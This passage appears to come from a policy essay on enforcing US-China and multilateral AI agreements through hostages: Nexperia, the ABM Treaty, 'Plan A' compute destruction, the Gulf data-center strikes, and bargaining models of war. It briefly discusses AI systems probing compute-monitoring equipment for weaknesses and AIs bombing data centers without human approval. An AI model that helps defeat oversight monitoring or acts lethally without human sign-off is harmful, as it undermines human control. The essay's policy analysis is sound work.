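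The Dutch state could therefore take control of Nexperia, and China could block the export of most of the company's products. Neither half of the company could work properly without the other. A data center is in a similar position when its host controls the building and its owner controls the spare parts and software.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law that allowed him to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that Europe would lose important technology and production. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder, and put almost all Nexperia's shares under a custodian. China had meanwhile banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. Nexperia's Dutch managers then stopped sending wafers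 to Dongguan.

The possibility of an export ban did not deter the Dutch government, which may not have expected one on this scale. The ban itself was more effective. China began to grant exemptions in November, after a trade truce with the United States. On November 19, Karremans suspended his order, which had been in force for 50 days.

This did not restore the company. The minister could not undo the court's measures, because the court had acted on a separate request from Nexperia's own managers. China had pressured a government that could return only part of what China wanted. In an AI project, a threat to keep a hostage until a partner reverses a breach would fail in the same way if courts or companies in the partner's country could continue the breach.

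Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations have since separated further. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the Dutch company lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in late 2025, though its revenue for the year held steady at $2.04 billion. Nexperia is now seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of setting up a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

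A full separation is possible but not certain. The court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a majority or minority stake. They deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech says they proposed doing so (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). In November the interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said the two halves could still reunite (TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

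Nexperia's Chinese half says it no longer needs European wafers. Its top executive, quoted in Zhang (2026), *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, said it reached mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cut-off. The article is from Chinese state media and the executive has an interest in sounding confident, but Yicai Global also describes a rebuilt supply chain.

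Mutual dependence of this kind protects a partnership only for as long as it takes each side to find a replacement. Replacing simple car chips in eleven months may be realistic. Frontier AI chips would probably take far longer, which makes them a stronger tie. But a state that planned to renege could start looking for replacements before anyone suspected it, leaving its partners less time in which they could hurt it.

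### What four cases can prove

All four cases are better evidence about what happens after a seizure than about whether the fear of seizure prevents cheating. When a hostage deters cheating, its owner keeps the agreement, and an outsider can rarely tell whether the owner feared losing the asset or never wanted to cheat.

Suppose 100 pairs of states have assets in each other's countries, and 20 pairs would break their agreements if they had nothing to lose. The risk of losing these assets stops 15 of those breaks. A researcher who looks for disputes will find only the other five and could conclude that the risk never deters anyone, even though it prevented three-quarters of the breaks. The 15 successes will look the same as the 80 pairs that would have kept their agreements anyway.

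Eurodif, the Russian reserves and Nexperia are well known because something went wrong, so they are more like the five failures. Urenco is a success, but its members also had a shared business, equal votes and alternative plants. The CIA report on Brazil is valuable because it describes what one government feared while it was deciding, but the reasons it lists do not include fear of losing property at a partner's plant.

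None of these arrangements was a full hostage scheme, in which the parties agree in advance what counts as a breach and what the penalty will be. Russia could only guess what it would lose by invading, and Iran learned from French judges that its loan was security for other debts. The failure of the Russian and Iranian arrangements and the survival of Urenco are therefore only weak evidence about whether a carefully designed pledge would work. The Iranian security account at the tribunal in The Hague was closer to such a pledge, but much less was at stake.

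Four chosen cases also cannot give a success rate. A better study would start from agreements rather than disputes. It could take every joint venture between governments in nuclear fuel, satellites and aircraft since 1950, record what each partner could have seized at the start, and count how many partners later reneged. Researchers would still have to account for states' tendency to put valuable assets in countries they already trust, which would make hostages look more effective than they are.

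## Data centers that a rival can destroy

The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other with assets that the holder could keep. But each can already destroy much of what the other owns, and some proposals would use that power to enforce an AI agreement. As with a kill switch, a country that used this power would gain no chips or money, but destroying a rival's data centers could start a war.

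### Mutual vulnerability and the ABM Treaty

Two sides are mutually vulnerable when each can do the other unacceptable damage and neither can prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable by the late 1960s. Each had enough nuclear missiles, many in submarines or hardened silos, to devastate the other even after suffering a surprise attack. This gave them a degree of crisis stability, which means that neither side expects to do better by striking first, even when war seems close.

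Missile defenses threatened to upset the balance, because a country with good defenses might strike first, destroy most of its enemy's missiles and shoot down the rest. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the two governments therefore promised not to defend their whole territories against long-range missiles. Each could protect two small areas with up to 100 interceptors per area, and in 1974 they agreed to limit themselves to one area each. The treaty barred both sides from interfering with the satellites that checked compliance, and set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss complaints. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice.

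Under the treaty, each country in effect left its cities as hostages by promising not to protect them, without having to move them. Both countries gave up fairly little by making this promise, since the defenses of the time were expensive and unreliable and both were vulnerable anyway. By contrast, a state that puts new data centers within a rival's reach creates a vulnerability it could have avoided.

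### Standing threats of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the leading AI powers are already vulnerable to one another in a similar way, a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, escalate to missile strikes on data centers.

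A rival's ability to destroy data centers is a standing threat that their owner has not agreed to. A hostage differs because the party that posts it accepts in advance the risk of losing the asset and the conditions under which it would be lost.

| | Standing threat of sabotage | Hostage agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Why the rival can reach the data center | The owner has not managed to protect it | The owner has agreed to leave it exposed |
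| What would lead to its destruction | Anything the rival finds threatening enough | A breach of the agreement |
| What the owner may do to protect it | Whatever it likes | Only what the agreement allows |
| How the owner would probably see its destruction | As an act of war | As a penalty, if it admits the breach |

The main objection to relying on sabotage is that states may not know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage depends on states observing each other's progress toward superintelligence, which is harder than proponents of this kind of deterrence acknowledge. A breakthrough in software, for example, would not appear in satellite photographs. A state could attack too late, or attack a project that posed no danger.

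One reply is that governments also have spies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who wants a US-China agreement on AI, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he assumes Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all American AI companies. If he is right, Beijing would probably hear of an American attempt to build superintelligence. Washington would need equally good sources in China for the threat to work both ways.

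A second objection is that a state could attack for economic or military reasons and cite fear of superintelligence as an excuse. The owner can also weaken the threat by burying its data centers or surrounding them with air defenses, since no equivalent of the ABM Treaty forbids this. Supporters can answer that a standing threat needs no negotiations, just as nuclear deterrence existed before any treaty limited it. That is an advantage if the two governments cannot agree on anything, but without agreed terms they have little guidance about which projects are safe to pursue.

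### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes agreed hostages. In its scenario, the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

Under Plan A, companies would stay separate and under their own governments, but they would have to publish their research, and each country could inspect the other's data centers. The two governments would ban intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves very rapidly. Although Plan A would not create a joint AI project, its method of enforcement could also protect one between rivals.

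The authors call that method mutually assured compute destruction. It covers the data centers that each country builds after signing. Kokotajlo describes two versions and recommends using both:

- **Switches held by the rival.** Each country's chips would need regular codes from the other to keep working, much like the licenses in Petrie's design.
- **Sites in third countries.** American companies would build their new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. If the deal collapsed, each government could send troops to take over the other's sites. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips first to keep them out of enemy hands.

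He recommends both because some people cannot imagine American companies building in Mongolia, while others distrust a technical device that an opponent might secretly disable.

### What destruction is meant to undo

Letting companies keep building data centers during a slowdown is dangerous because a country with more chips could reach superintelligence faster if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is one year from superintelligence in 2029 and agrees with a rival to wait. By 2033 it has far more chips and may be only a month away if the deal breaks down. Destroying the new data centers would return both countries to roughly the compute they had when they made the deal.

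In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder because it could make an intelligence explosion much faster. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Davidson therefore estimates that an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

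A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that compute is only one input to research. More chips won't speed up an experiment that takes a week, and making a year of progress in a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay at once. So the estimate for 2040 is probably too extreme. But even if the explosion took a few months, the other country would have little time to respond.

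Even after its chips were destroyed, each country would still know what it had learned during the deal, including its rival's published research. It could also rebuild quickly if it still had its chip factories and a large workforce of robots. Davidson points out that Plan A therefore confines factories and robots to special zones that the rival can also destroy. He concludes that carrying out the threat would eventually mean destroying most of the physical economy.

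A cheater would need the exposed data centers to exploit its lead, just as it would need the pledged chips compared earlier with a cash bond. Destroying the data centers would therefore remove much of its gain, if the rival can reach most of them, notice the cheating and act in time. Both countries also have to believe that this response would not lead to war or leave one of them much worse off than the other.

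### How much compute the rival could reach

Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centers that states could declare and inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives a similar figure. Inspectors could find the largest sites by their size and power use, and trace other chips through manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project thinks these methods would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

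The exposed share would be small at first because data centers built before the deal would stay at home. But Plan A has compute growing about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. If all the growth took place at exposed sites, they would hold 80% of total compute after one year and 99% after three, so the hostage would grow along with the temptation to break the deal.

A country might still gather its undeclared chips in a secret laboratory. The AI Futures Project imagined a Chinese one beneath a hydroelectric power station and worked out how much electricity it would need and how smuggled chips would reach it. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo says it would pose little threat for a couple of years but could become dangerous over decades.

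Spreading training over many small computers is not yet a practical alternative. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run of this kind reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Plan A estimates that a frontier run would need 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

These figures make it plausible that the exposed sites would hold most of the compute, but only if inspections work. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Dave Friedman (who did not write *The Hostage Problem*), notes that the project's own assessment lists essential monitoring systems that do not yet exist. Some of the core work has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario moves from early prototypes to nearly complete worldwide accounting in about three years.

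Cost is a smaller obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center.

### Noticing cheating in time

Plan A relies more on constant openness than on occasional inspections. Companies would publish live records of what their research data centers were doing, so academics, competitors and foreign governments could look for signs of danger. Kokotajlo argues that this is much faster than a monthly audit, which would leave a company free to cheat until the next visit. Companies would also find it harder to fool the whole research community than a few officials.

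Davidson doubts that the monitoring would hold up against a state determined to defeat it. A cheater could have millions of expert-level AIs search the monitoring equipment for weaknesses. He proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work, but concedes that the people who strengthen the monitoring have to study the same weaknesses. The cheater could also keep copying its new model weights and research to a safe place, so it would still be ahead after losing its data centers.

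Even a short delay could matter. If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, as in Davidson's estimate for 2033, a rival that needed three days to detect it and decide how to respond would use up about a fifth of that time. If the explosion took 14 hours, the rival would have to respond the same day.

The other government also has to decide whether what it sees is dangerous. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know that it can. In AI, the warning might be experts disagreeing about a research paper. Kokotajlo accepts that dangerous research may look ambiguous, and says he worries most that regulators will approve something that turns out to be unsafe. He thinks publicity helps because a company's competitors have reason to point out risks the company plays down.

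Some breaches would be much clearer, such as disconnecting the monitoring equipment or turning inspectors away. An agreement that allowed destruction only after such acts would lead to fewer mistakes, but it would not cover dangerous research that a company conducted openly.

### The attacks on Gulf data centers

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers put some of them out of action for months. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), Iran sent the first swarms of drones the day after the United States and Israel began attacking it. More than six months later, an Amazon site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline.

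Amazon told customers to move their data to other regions and gave no date for finishing the repairs. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported the same problem on September 15. The advice came too late for some customers, who permanently lost data. Amazon keeps separate groups of data centers in each region so that customers can rely on copies in one group if another fails. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* describes how this protection fell short when the attacks damaged several facilities in the same region.

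After the July attack, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that they claimed to have destroyed it with cruise missiles. Amazon had not restored the Bahrain site by September, which is consistent with heavy damage but does not show how much of that damage the July attack caused.

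Iran's armed forces are far weaker than those of China or the United States, so either country could probably do at least as much damage to an undefended site. But Plan A requires that an attacker be able to destroy nearly all the chips, not just the cooling systems and power lines. If the exposed sites held 10,000 times as much compute as the world had at signing, an attack that destroyed 99% of the chips would still leave 100 times the original amount. Switches on every chip could help the attacker disable the rest, unless the owner had already disabled the switches.

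The owner might also defend its sites. Davidson warns that a cheater could disrupt its rival's military operations and fly in troops to protect the data centers for as long as possible. He suggests banning each country's forces from anywhere near the country that hosts its sites. Like the ABM Treaty, the ban would be meant to keep the hostage exposed.

Mongolia would make such a defense difficult because it borders only China and Russia, so American forces would have to cross one of them to get there. But every American shipment of chips and spare parts would have to do the same, and China could slow these deliveries whenever it wanted a concession, without destroying anything.

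A third AI power would complicate the arrangement. Davidson expects that if Europe caught up, some of its data centers would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could not destroy all of Europe's compute alone, so it would have to rely on China to destroy the rest. If China and Europe broke the deal together, the United States could not stop them.

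### Whether destruction would lead to war

Kokotajlo wants destroying data centers to be an "off-ramp" from world war. At present, China would have to fire missiles at places such as Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, to destroy American data centers. He thinks such strikes could easily lead to a third world war. He thinks taking over a site in Mongolia would be much less provocative, though he concedes that it could also lead to war.

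The Gulf attacks are weak evidence about whether destroying a data center in peacetime would start a war. The sites were American property in third countries, much like Plan A's, but Iran hit them during a war that had already begun. In *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, Tangermann (2026) saw no sign in mid-September that the fighting was letting up, even though the two governments had signed a memorandum in June to end it. A state that destroys data centers in the hope of settling a dispute cannot count on the other side to stop there.

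Dave Friedman argues that deliberately vulnerable data centers could make a crisis more dangerous. Each government might be tempted to strike first, seize or sabotage the other's sites, or destroy them during a false alarm. He contrasts these data centers with nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. An owner that expects to lose its data centers is under pressure to use them while it still can.

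This comparison is imperfect because the data centers are hostages rather than weapons. If China destroyed the American sites in Mongolia, the United States would still have the troops, missiles and switches it needed to destroy the Chinese sites in Canada. Striking first would not save China's own data centers, so China would have less reason to hurry than a country whose missiles were about to be hit on the ground.

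But Friedman's concern applies in at least two situations. A government that expected to lose its compute within days might start an intelligence explosion immediately, to use the chips while it still had them. And if its armed forces depended on AI running at the exposed sites, an attack on those sites would also weaken its ability to retaliate. Keeping military AI on separate computers at home would reduce the second danger, but the rival would then want to know how large those computers were.

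A false alarm is more likely to escalate when both countries can shut off each other's chips. Suppose a technical fault prevents China's codes from reaching the American chips. Washington cannot tell at first whether China has stopped sending them on purpose, and might respond by cutting off the Chinese chips. Longer-lasting codes would reduce this risk but, like the 30-day licenses described earlier, would delay the penalty.

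### The countries in between

Dave Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than as sovereign states with their own interests, and that the sites would make them potential battlefields in someone else's dispute. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers there, especially when the reason for building them in Canada is that it is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz does not think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work.

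Kokotajlo replies that the plan does not depend on these two countries. He expects many governments to want the sites because hosting would give them influence over AI. Mongolia has no AI industry and may fear missing out, so it could ask for part ownership or the right to see what happens inside. But a host can also destroy the data centers on its soil. Kokotajlo thinks talks about who may destroy which data centers could easily fail.

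Canada is an American ally and might invite American forces in. Mongolia would have to let Chinese troops cross its border, and might have no realistic way to refuse. If China invaded, Mongolia would bear part of the penalty for an American breach despite having broken no promise. A treaty could set the conditions for entry in advance, but the host would then have to judge, perhaps in a few hours, whether a breach had occurred.

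Companies may not want to build on exposed land either. OpenAI planned to take 20% of the capacity of the large campus in Abu Dhabi, but as of September 2026 it had not signed a lease, according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. If the attacks in the Gulf are part of the reason, investors would probably be even more reluctant to put data centers on sites chosen so that a rival could attack them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects Plan A to cause a huge stock market crash at first. The two governments might have to order their companies to build abroad and compensate them for the risk.

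### Unequal losses

If destroying the data centers would hurt one country much less than the other, that country might break the deal, or even trigger the destruction on purpose. *Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China could do this if its economy depended less on AI chips than the American economy did. China would suffer too, but might come out stronger than its rival. American leaders who foresaw this would have reason to reject the plan.

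Davidson finds an imbalance in the other direction. Under Plan A, China nearly catches up in compute, and by 2040 the United States has 35% of the world total and China 20%. But each country, in proportion to what it owned before the deal, keeps some chips in storage where the rival cannot destroy them. The table sets the world's compute before the deal at 100 and uses Davidson's growth figures.

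| | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |
| In 2040, under the deal | 350,000 | 200,000 | 1.75 to 1 |
| After both sides destroy the exposed sites | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |

Both countries would lose more than 99.9% of their compute, but China would also lose almost all the progress it has made. The United States might therefore suffer more economically, while China might end up further behind in the race that followed. China would still have some advantages from the published research and, most likely, the latest chip technology. Nobody can predict which of these differences would matter more.

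The members could try to even out the losses by adjusting how many chips each may store at home. If China were allowed to keep 40 units, the American advantage after a breakdown would be only two to one. But the United States would then give up a lead it has today. Dave Friedman sees this as a basic obstacle to Plan A, because the chance to catch up that would attract China to the terms would also make them hard for the United States to accept.

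### Whether either country would carry out the threat

Davidson's greatest concern is that the victim of a breach would not respond. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace between nuclear powers because it deters each from striking first. Under Plan A, the same fear discourages the victim from punishing the breach. If the United States reneged, China could destroy the American data centers, but it would then expect to lose its own.

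Suppose that American domination would cost China $50 trillion, and that losing its own data centers and factories would cost it $5 trillion. China should respond only if doing so would reduce the chance of domination by more than 10 percentage points. If AI became so important that losing the data centers and factories would cost $25 trillion, the response would have to reduce that chance by more than 50 points. So the threat to respond could become less believable as the hostage became more valuable.

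Destruction might not reduce the chance of domination. The United States could already have moved its new weights and research elsewhere, and it would have ten times China's compute after both sides lost their exposed sites. Davidson thinks the threat would work only as long as both governments firmly believed that an intelligence explosion could lead to AI taking control from humans. A new president might not share that belief, and the companies that would lose property would lobby hard against acting on it.

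Kokotajlo answers that destroying the data centers is supposed to do enormous harm. He does not want governments to destroy each other's compute over a tariff, so the option should appeal to them only when they fear something even worse. China would use it if it thought the United States was about to conquer the world. Lesser dangers would call for ordinary pressure, such as trade restrictions.

Kokotajlo accepts that this leaves a gap. An American government might decide that superintelligence was safe enough and go ahead, while other countries were worried but not enough to wreck their own economies. He says the United States would then call their bluff, and everyone else would have to hope for the best. He still considers this better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

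Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers after a breach without waiting for human approval. The penalty would then no longer depend on anyone's nerve, but, as with other automatic penalties, a false alarm would be much more dangerous. He leans toward starting with a different plan, which would ban new data centers and chip factories and let the software improve slowly. If that deal broke down, both countries would need years to build more compute.

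Kokotajlo calls a ban on new data centers a reasonable alternative, but points out that governments can destroy data centers but not algorithms. Extra compute would also let companies use safer, less efficient methods. The choice depends largely on whether governments would destroy the sites. If they would not, the ban is safer because it does not require them to destroy anything.

### Settling disputes before anyone acts

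*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A gives each country the power to cripple the other but no procedure for settling disagreements. It asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators do not. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban.

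The reviewer argues that an agreement should narrow what the parties can fight about. Without rules, the result depends on which side can make the more convincing threat, and that side may not be right about the danger. The reviewer also suspects that the parties will struggle to agree on rules, because the United States would probably reject any tie-breaking vote that China accepted, and vice versa.

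A Plan A co-author replied to the review that the team had debated how much structure to include. The co-author offered to adopt a better system if someone proposed one, and argued that openness combined with mutually assured compute destruction would be significantly better than having neither. That may be true once the deal is in force, but the reviewer argues that governments might never sign it, because it would require them to accept a definite risk to their economies in exchange for protection against a danger that still seems vague.

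The ABM Treaty shows that a procedure for handling disputes can help preserve an agreement when governments have time to use it. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The two governments argued about it, partly in the treaty's commission, until the Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty survived the six-year dispute because an unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no quick advantage, but governments might have only weeks to resolve a dispute about AI research.

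The two governments could gain some time by agreeing on what happens while they argue. For example, either one could order a 30-day halt to a disputed line of research in both countries while inspectors examined it, without needing a tie-breaking vote. A government could abuse the rule to delay a rival's work, but it would have to stop its own companies from doing the same research. The rule would not settle who was right, and if the two sides still disagreed after 30 days, they would go back to threatening each other.

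## Partners who gave up their own AI programs, and a growing gap in power

The United States and China could each destroy much of the other's compute. Most smaller members of a joint project could not do this to its leader, and they would hardly want to attack an ally whose AI they relied on. Of the eight other founders in the Intelsat-style plan, only Britain has nuclear weapons, and it draws its missiles from a pool that the United States maintains. If these states close their frontier programs, they need another way to make the leader lose by reneging, one that keeps working as the leader grows stronger.

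### What the partners can still withhold

Besides the chip cut-off, MacAskill's list of "sticks" in Forethought's plan includes closing markets to American AI, banning citizens from working on it, and starting a rival program, an "Airbus for AGI". He also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. The peaceful threats could help persuade the United States to join and deter it from reneging.

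| Pressure | Who could apply it | When the United States would feel it | When it would stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding machines, materials or memory chips | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | Within months for memory and materials, after a year or more for machines | When the United States can make its own, or has enough chips already |
| Closing markets | Large economies, above all the EU | Soon after the ban | When AI makes foreign sales unimportant |
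| Withdrawing staff | Countries with many researchers in American laboratories | At once, if the staff obey | When AI does the research |
| Restarting a program | Countries that kept researchers and compute | After years | When the American lead is too large to close |

Chip supplies are the strongest of these. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. German companies make the mirrors and lasers for them. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *Part III* of their study of hardware guarantees that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

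Replacing these suppliers is hard. The Netherlands has not allowed EUV exports to China since 2019, and at the end of 2025 China still had no EUV machine in commercial use. The United States would start from a better position, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the machines' light source. Washington could also respond to a Dutch embargo by blocking exports of that light source.

A supply cut-off works slowly. If American compute would otherwise double every year, one year without new supplies would leave the United States with half the compute it had expected, and three years would leave it with an eighth. Forethought's plan might slow the effect further. To attract the United States, the partners would guarantee it a certain number of chips and encourage ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to expand, so the United States would have more chips to use after a cut-off.

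Closing markets would hurt American companies sooner. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. But Germany and the Netherlands could not close the European market alone, because the EU makes trade policy for all its members. A government that banned American AI would also cut off its own users, which is the harm it wanted to prevent.

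A ban on working for American laboratories could take effect overnight, but many researchers would probably ignore it. Much of the foreign talent in American AI comes from China and India, which would not be founders. MacAskill thinks foreign researchers may become reluctant anyway if their work would leave the United States completely dominant. But AGI could do their work too, so the leader would stop needing them around the time it had the most to gain from reneging.

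Restarting a program is the slowest response. If the project has moved on to training runs of 10²⁹ calculations, a partner that kept to the treaty's limit of 10²⁷ has only trained models using at most a hundredth as many. MacAskill thinks a rival program is more realistic if AGI is still a long way off. He also suggests that countries could buy as many chips as possible and promise to use them only in an international project. Such a stockpile would shorten a restart, and so would a small research team if the treaty let each partner keep one.

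MacAskill concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to act differently if they believe they are about to lose all power. He adds that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the plan asks little of the United States, which would still make most decisions. This is a reasonable argument that the threats could persuade the United States to sign, but a much weaker argument that they could keep it sharing AGI once it has the technology and could gain a great deal by stopping.

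### Leverage that shrinks as the leader grows

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI systems, and parts of the model apply by analogy to states. In it, a stronger party that doesn't care about a weaker one will concede at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without the weaker party's cooperation, plus the damage the weaker party could do, as a fraction of that output.

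Suppose American output would fall by 30% without the partners' supplies, and the partners could do further damage worth 10% of output. The United States would then concede at most 40% of its output to keep the partners cooperating. If its output grows tenfold while the damage stays the same in dollars, the damage is worth only 1% of output, and the limit falls to 31%. If the United States also learns to replace most of the supplies and would lose only 5% without them, the limit falls to 6%. Growth alone therefore weakens a partner that can only threaten a fixed loss, but not a supplier whose product remains essential.

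Mohseni also finds that suppliers have no leverage if they can undercut one another. If any of several countries could provide an input, the leader would play them off against each other, and each would get no more than it could without a deal. The Netherlands is therefore in a strong position, while New Zealand is in a weak one and would have to rely on the Dutch to stop ASML's exports on its behalf, at great cost to a Dutch company. The partners could promise one another such help in advance, and MacAskill recommends that they form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington.

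The partners also have reason to negotiate the lasting terms early. Aarne and Petrie expect that states falling behind in AI may prefer to use their military and economic leverage while they still have it. The Intelsat-style treaty would instead leave the lasting terms for later. Its members would replace the interim arrangement within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. The original Intelsat also began with interim terms, and the United States later accepted a smaller vote, but in an AI project the final negotiations could take place when the partners have the least to bargain with. They could protect themselves somewhat by insisting that the interim terms, including any pledges, stay in force if the talks fail.

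### Powell's account of war

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer to war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that states sometimes fight anyway, even when neither is mistaken about the other's strength, because a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep to the division later.

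Suppose A and B share a stream of benefits. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and war destroys 20% of the total. B can expect 40% of the benefits if it fights now. But A's chance of winning is about to rise to 90%. After that, A could expect 72% by fighting and would accept nothing less, so it can credibly promise B at most 28%. B does better to fight now, although both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%.

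If A's chance of winning rose only to 70%, A could credibly promise B 44%, and B would have no reason to fight. When both states care enough about the future, B fights if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the share that war destroys. With *d* at 0.2, the danger begins when Δ exceeds 0.25. A large, rapid power shift is therefore more dangerous than a small one.

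Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the same point without the mathematics. Both states would prefer a guarantee to war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

B has other ways to secure its share while it still can. Powell's argument covers any costly step taken for that purpose, such as a coup in domestic politics. B could refuse to join a joint AI project, leave it early, or secretly keep a rival program going. Each would waste some of the benefits of cooperation.

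A could try to prevent this by paying B in advance. In the example, A could give B everything the two produce before the power shift and 28% of what they produce afterward. B would accept if the early period accounted for at least a sixth of the total value. But an AI project may have little to share in its first years, when it may still be building data centers.

More information would not necessarily help. Powell describes how Britain, as it learned more about Hitler in 1939, became increasingly confident that it was unwilling to make the concessions he wanted, and went to war. Inspections could similarly cause a break if they showed that a partner was close to dominance.

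### Patell and Guest's signaling games

Patell and Guest build on Powell's problem in the model described earlier, where B cannot tell whether A is restrained or aggressive. They vary the kind of signal A sends, but each game has the same three steps:

1. A sends a costly signal of its restraint.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c*.
3. If B holds back, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. B loses *V* if A does, and *V* is larger than *c*.

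The figures in the table are invented. Each side loses 20 in a war, and dominating B is worth 100 to an aggressive A but nothing to a restrained one. Peace without any signal counts as zero.

| What happens | Restrained A | Aggressive A |
|---|---|---|
| A sends no signal and B attacks | −20 | −20 |
| A spends 15 and B holds back | −15 | 85 |
| A spends 120 and B holds back | −120 | −20 |
| A pledges 15 and B holds back | 0 | 85 |
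| A pledges 100 and B holds back | 0 | 0 |

Money that A spends at the start, for example to build a data center as a gift for a partner, is a sunk cost. Both an aggressive A and a restrained A would gladly spend 15 to avoid losing 20 in a war, so B can't learn from the gift which kind A is. The gift would have to cost more than 120 to deter an aggressive A from giving it, but a restrained A would not spend more than 20. An aggressive A gains more from being left alone, so it will always spend at least as much as a restrained one. Regular payments that A owes in any case, such as the upkeep of the partner's data center, fail for the same reason.

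A forfeitable pledge works differently because A loses it only if it exploits its advantage. If dominating B is worth 100 to an aggressive A, a pledge of 15 still leaves it a gain of 85. The pledge removes A's reason to dominate B only if it is at least 100. These figures assume that A is certain to forfeit the pledge. In practice A might keep it, so the pledge would have to be larger.

Both an aggressive A and a restrained A would make the pledge, so B learns nothing from it about A's intentions. Patell and Guest describe one exception. An aggressive A may fear that B will catch up if A doesn't use its advantage. Suppose A counts this danger as a loss of 30, which is worse than a war. If the penalty for exploiting its advantage is more than 120, A would rather fight at once than accept the penalty, so its refusal reveals that it is aggressive. In practice, a restrained A might also refuse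 because it feared false alarms or angry voters.

Damage to reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

### When the leader's government changes

Even if B is sure that A's present government is restrained, its successor may be aggressive. Let *p* be the chance that A turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the pledge is too small to stop an aggressive government, the limit mentioned earlier applies, and B holds back only if

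*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

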